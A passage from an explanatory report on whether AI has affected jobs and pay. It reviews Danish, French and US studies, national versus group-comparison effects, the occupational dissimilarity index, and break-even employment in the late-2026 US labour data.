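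The best British evidence comparing jobs by their exposure to AI is about pay. Henseke and colleagues found that the pay advantage of exposed jobs has shrunk, which agrees with the US employer survey. But the decline began before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it.

### Denmark

Denmark, like Finland and Norway, keeps administrative records of nearly everyone's job and pay. Studies that use these records largely avoid the sampling error that limits every CPS study of AI, but chance differences between occupations can still affect their results. The records also don't show whether people without jobs are looking for one, so researchers can't use them to reproduce the unemployment rate in a household survey.

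Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) combined these records with two surveys of chatbot use, in late 2023 and 2024, which covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare changes in earnings and hours between workers who did and did not use chatbots, and between workers whose employers did and did not encourage chatbot use. They found no significant effect on either outcome in any of the occupations, and their confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1 per cent.

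This null result is much more informative than those from the CPS. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, so pay would have risen by about 3 per cent if employers had passed on the full value. At most about a third of that can have reached workers. The result also makes it even less likely that AI caused the gain Chen and colleagues estimated for exposed US occupations, which was about $130 a week in late-2024 dollars, or 11 per cent of median full-time pay.

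The Danish estimate conflicts less with the finding that US pay in exposed occupations fell behind by about 5 per cent. If AI lowers the market rate for all translators, including those who never use it, comparing translators who use chatbots with those who do not would show no difference. Comparing translators with less exposed workers would show a fall. Collective agreements, which cover most Danish employees, may also slow changes in pay, and the data end before AI agents came into wide use.

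For young workers, the Danish results look more like the American ones. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), a later paper by Humlum and Vestergaard, finds the same pattern by age as the US payroll records, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. But the changes at individual firms are unrelated to whether those firms encourage their staff to use AI.

If AI reduces the need for beginners, junior employment should fall most at the firms that use it most. Using US résumés and job adverts, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms that adopted AI early may have been planning to cut junior jobs anyway, so this result could exaggerate AI's effect.

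The Danish measure could also understate AI's effect. Encouragement is a weak sign of adoption, because staff can use a chatbot without being asked and a firm can automate a task without encouraging anyone to use one. AI can also reduce hiring at firms that avoid it. If a translation agency's customers start translating their own letters with a chatbot, the agency will hire fewer beginners whatever its policy. Remote work and disrupted schooling would also affect firms regardless of their AI policy, so those explanations fit the Danish result without extra assumptions.

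Meng and Chen compare the Danish job losses with the time AI saves. If young workers lost jobs and older workers' employment stayed the same, the lost jobs would equal 34 to 36 per cent of the time saved, or 40 to 43 per cent under another set of assumptions. The losses are therefore small enough for AI to have caused them, but the calculation doesn't show that it did.

### France

French employers generally find it harder to dismiss permanent staff than American employers do, so AI should affect hiring in France before it affects the number of employees. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, published by the French central bank in October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Contract terminations have also fallen. Firms that say they use AI intensively do not differ significantly from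 other firms in total employment.

Hiring can fall without reducing the number of workers if departures fall too. If an employer that used to hire 60 people a month and lose 60 now hires 54 and loses 54, its workforce stays the same size, but six fewer people get a job there each month. This mostly hurts young people looking for a first permanent job.

Employers may be hiring less because AI does some of the work, or because fewer workers are leaving and need to be replaced. The same question arises with US payroll records, which show separations falling after 2022 as hiring slowed. A general fall in departures would explain the French gap only if departures fell more in exposed occupations. A switch from permanent to fixed-term contracts would also reduce permanent hiring without reducing the number of young people in work.

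The Banque de France and Danish studies both compare firms by their use of AI, and neither finds a clear difference in total employment. Both results are consistent with a gap between occupations. A firm that uses AI heavily may hire fewer clerks and more engineers, and the young people it turns away may find work at a firm that uses AI less.

Programming is the clearest case of agreement between France and the United States. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, finds that employment in the most exposed activities, especially computer programming, has begun to fall in both countries over the past two years, mostly among young entrants. Output in these activities, measured by value added, has been rising. This suggests that demand for software has not simply collapsed, and it is consistent with AI making programmers more productive. But firms that hired too many people during the pandemic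 could also have kept output growing with fewer staff, so AI may not be the cause.

DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, sees a slowdown in young people's employment but concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. It adds that firms sometimes cite AI to hide other reasons for layoffs, so counting the layoffs that employers attribute to AI would not settle the question either.

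## Judging what the national figures show

Most studies of AI and jobs compare workers who are more exposed to AI with workers who are less exposed. Governments usually want to know whether the whole country has fewer jobs or lower pay than it would have had without AI. This national effect can differ from the gap between the two groups in size and even in direction.

### What a comparison leaves out

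Suppose AI changes unemployment by n percentage points among less exposed workers and by n + d among exposed ones. Subtracting one from the other gives d, and n disappears. If exposed workers make up a share w of the labour force, the effect on the national rate is:

national effect = n + w × d

Economists call n the missing intercept. In a regression, the month terms absorb it along with everything else that affects all occupations together. It can be positive or negative. Displaced clerks spend less in shops and restaurants, which then need fewer staff. But cheaper services leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere. Companies building data centres also hire electricians. The table gives invented changes in unemployment, in percentage points, for a country where a quarter of the labour force is exposed.

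| What AI does | Exposed workers | Other workers | Gap a study finds | National rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending falls and all employers cut back | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Software replaces some clerks | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Software replaces some clerks, but AI investment creates jobs everywhere | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

In the first case, a study would find no difference between the groups, even though AI raised national unemployment by 0.4 points. In the other two cases, it would find the same gap between the groups, but national unemployment rises in one and falls in the other.

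The 19 per cent shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in young people's employment has the same ambiguity. If two groups of young workers each start at 1,000, the shortfall is 19 per cent whether the exposed group shrinks to 810 and the other stays the same, or the exposed group stays the same and the other grows to 1,235. Total employment falls by 190 in the first case and rises by 235 in the second. The payroll records lie in between, with employment down 11 per cent in the exposed group and up 10 per cent in the other.

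Employment among workers of all ages at the firms in that study grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Both figures probably overstate national growth, because the sample includes only firms that appear in the records for the whole period.

Comparisons between firms also don't show the effect on total employment. SIEPR cites a study in which firms that bought business AI tools increased their employment by 10 per cent over the next two years. If a translation agency with AI wins customers from one without it, the first hires and the second cuts staff. Comparing the two would show a large gain from AI, even if the total number of translators had not changed. Firms that buy AI may also have already been growing faster.

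To estimate a national effect, researchers have to say what would have happened without AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an attempt by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study work. The groups projected white-collar employment to the present from its 2005 to 2019 growth trend. Actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, is 1.5 million below that projection.

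Roughly 700,000 of those missing jobs are an actual decline in white-collar work since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so are growth that would have happened if the old trend had continued. That assumption is doubtful because the labour force now grows much more slowly. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so some of the people missing from white-collar work probably have jobs elsewhere. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

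### How fast the mix of jobs is changing

The Budget Lab at Yale looks at the whole workforce instead. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues measured how much the mix of occupations changed after ChatGPT's release and compared that with the changes in the years after computers and the internet arrived. They explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, they would expect the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations to fall.

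The standard measure of a change in mix is the dissimilarity index:

index = ½ × Σ |occupation's share of workers now − its share at the start|

Here is an example with three occupations.

| Occupation | Share at the start (%) | Share now (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 30 | 27 | −3 |
| Drivers | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| Nurses | 20 | 22 | +2 |

Without their signs, the changes add up to 6 percentage points, and half of that is 3. So 3 per cent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. Halving the sum avoids counting each of these workers twice, once in the occupation they left and once in the one they joined.

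The index would also be 3 if clerks had gained three points and the other occupations had lost three in total. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the shares would stay the same and the index would be zero, even though unemployment would rise sharply. The index also does not capture changes within an occupation, such as a clerk now checking letters that software has drafted.

Chance also pushes the index up, because errors in opposite directions add together instead of cancelling out. Suppose the CPS drew two separate samples of 44,000 workers from an unchanged workforce divided into 500 equal occupations. Each occupation would have about 88 people in each sample, and the two counts would typically differ by about 11. The index would be about 6, or about 1.3 with 22 broad groups. Pooling a year of answers reduces this noise. Comparing the result with earlier periods also helps,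 since they had noise too, though response rates were higher then.

Gimbel's team found that the mix of jobs had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the earlier periods, but that the faster change began before the release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed very steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs was not rising. An update in early 2026 again found stability and described anxiety about AI's effects as largely speculative, according to Fortune (2026). The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

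The team say their method might miss a small disruption but would detect a very large one. Meng and Chen's extreme case, full displacement, would eliminate about 3.5 million jobs, or 2 per cent of employment. By a rough calculation, that would add at most about two points to the index, even if everyone displaced found work in another occupation. A steady occupational mix is therefore strong evidence against the loss of tens of millions of jobs but only weak evidence against the loss of one or two million.

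Computers eventually transformed office work, but Gimbel's team point out that this took decades. If AI follows the same course, its first four years should look uneventful, so the historical benchmark is less reassuring than it sounds.

### Why unemployment fell while employers cut jobs

US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent. In *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, Wolfers (2026) found that since 2000 unemployment had fallen only once before in a quarter of such weak job growth.

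The job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, so the two can give conflicting results by chance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it exceeds about 122,000 for payrolls or about 650,000 for household employment. A loss of 6,000 jobs is therefore hard to distinguish from the gain economists expected.

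The larger reason is that the labour force is growing slowly. The number of new jobs that keeps unemployment steady is called break-even employment growth, a benchmark that Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, estimate from population trends and immigration records. A simple version is:

break-even jobs a month = monthly growth in the labour force × (1 − unemployment rate)

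This formula requires a reliable figure for the labour force, and the most quoted one is misleading. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year to November, but that figure compares data from before and after the January 2026 population revision. Berger used the smoother Bureau of Labor Statistics series, which allows for the revision, and found that the labour force grew by 337,000, down from more than 1 million the year before.

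Labor force growth of 337,000 a year, or about 28,000 a month, gives a break-even figure of about 27,000 jobs a month, while growth of 1 million a year gives about 80,000. Payrolls grew by an average of 58,000 a month over the six months to November, according to Berger. That was enough to lower unemployment in 2026 but would have been too little a year earlier. Other break-even estimates are lower still. Axios' *Rock-bottom immigration rates leave mark on U.S. economy* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the figure close to zero.

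Immigration accounts for much of the slowdown. More people left the United States than arrived in 2025, and the same is likely for 2026, according to Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026). The population is also ageing. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘The labor force is close to stalling out’* that, according to Bank of America economists, the working-age population has nearly stopped growing and immigration can slow ageing but not reverse it.

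Most of the fall in the November unemployment rate came from people leaving the labour force. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month. Berger's unrounded rate of 4.03 per cent implies about 200,000 fewer unemployed people than in October, so the number of people in work barely changed.

Rainey describes this as a fall for the wrong reason, but two different events produce the same totals. An unemployed accountant may stop looking for work, or a working accountant may retire and an unemployed one take the job. In both cases, the labour force and the number of unemployed people each fall by one, and employment stays the same. Only the first is a sign of a weak job market.

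Other national figures do not suggest that large numbers of people gave up looking for work in 2026. Few people aged 25 to 54 retire, and the share of them in work was unchanged in November at 80.7 per cent. In October, 448,000 people had given up searching because they believed there were no jobs for them, little changed from September. Participation, the share of the population in the labour force, fell half a point between January and August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation — August 2026* (2026), but had recovered most of that by October.

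### Looking for AI in the autumn figures

A slow-growing labour force holds down both job growth and unemployment, so the weak job growth of late 2026 is poor evidence that AI is destroying jobs, and low unemployment is poor evidence that it is harmless. If the labour force had grown by 1 million over the year with the same number of jobs, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.4 per cent instead of 4.0. This calculation overstates the difference, because extra people would also spend money and so create jobs, but it shows how slower population growth can hide weak demand for workers.

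The median unemployed person had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks in November, a five-year high, but Berger considers this a false alarm. Nearly all of the fall in unemployment over the year was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less, so the median rose even though the number of longer searches did not. If AI had kept a growing number of people out of work, the number of long searches should have risen, unless many of those people stopped looking.

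Some of the job gains may come from AI. Manufacturing added 101,000 jobs between December 2025 and October 2026, including 7,000 in October at makers of computers and electronics, and Rainey credits AI investment for manufacturing's growth in November. Professional and business services, which include many exposed office jobs, had added 269,000 since October 2025. The information industry, which includes software publishers, lost about 33,000 between August and October. A comparison of occupations would capture only part of AI's effect on jobs, because a factory worker whose job depends on data-centre spending counts in the less exposed group and makes the exposed group look worse.

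Pay is just as hard to interpret. Hourly wages rose 3.0 per cent over the year to November while prices rose 3.7 per cent, so real pay fell. Because inflation cuts everyone's real pay, the fall is weak evidence about AI's effects unless workers exposed to AI fared differently from others.

Economists outside the AI debate disagreed about the same report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because few people were left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" because of how little hiring there was. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas expects slow job growth to become normal, with rising productivity making up for more of the shortfall. AI could be part of that account, but the November figures can't confirm it.

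### Where the researchers disagree

Gimbel's team and SIEPR's Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal argue that AI has had little effect on total employment so far. Their evidence includes the steady mix of occupations and the similar rise in unemployment among the most and least exposed workers. SIEPR adds that job adverts for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year. In an Atlanta Fed survey it cites, 80 per cent of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. SIEPR also notes that firms invested heavily in computers in the 1980s, but measurable returns came only in the late 1990s.

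Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's first finding is that AI has not displaced workers across the economy, although their work is often presented as opposing the view above. They argue that AI may first be harming a small group, young people starting out in exposed jobs. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which publishes their work, says it aims to make AI's effects measurable and not to declare them settled.

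The two groups disagree mainly about what caused the young workers' losses. SIEPR finds the early timing surprising because AI could do very little in 2022, but accepts that AI is a more plausible cause from 2024 on. It concludes that AI may be partly responsible for the tough market for recent graduates. Gimbel's team also say their results are consistent with AI harming early-career workers, but that a weakening job market could explain them too.

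Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence on how AI affects demand for workers as inconclusive, and claims of harm to particular groups as premature. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They also report some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available, which fits the view that working from home, rather than AI, has hurt beginners.

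Meng and Chen argue that null results from the CPS can't show that AI's effect is small, because their calculations from the survey could not rule out even full displacement. This is a serious objection to conclusions that rest on the survey alone. It matters less for SIEPR's conclusion, which also rests on firms' reports and their uneven adoption of AI. Executives may still understate the effect, since a manager who never advertised a junior post may not think of it as a change in headcount.

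Brynjolfsson's team and SIEPR could both be right, because job losses confined to people in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI would barely change the national unemployment rate.
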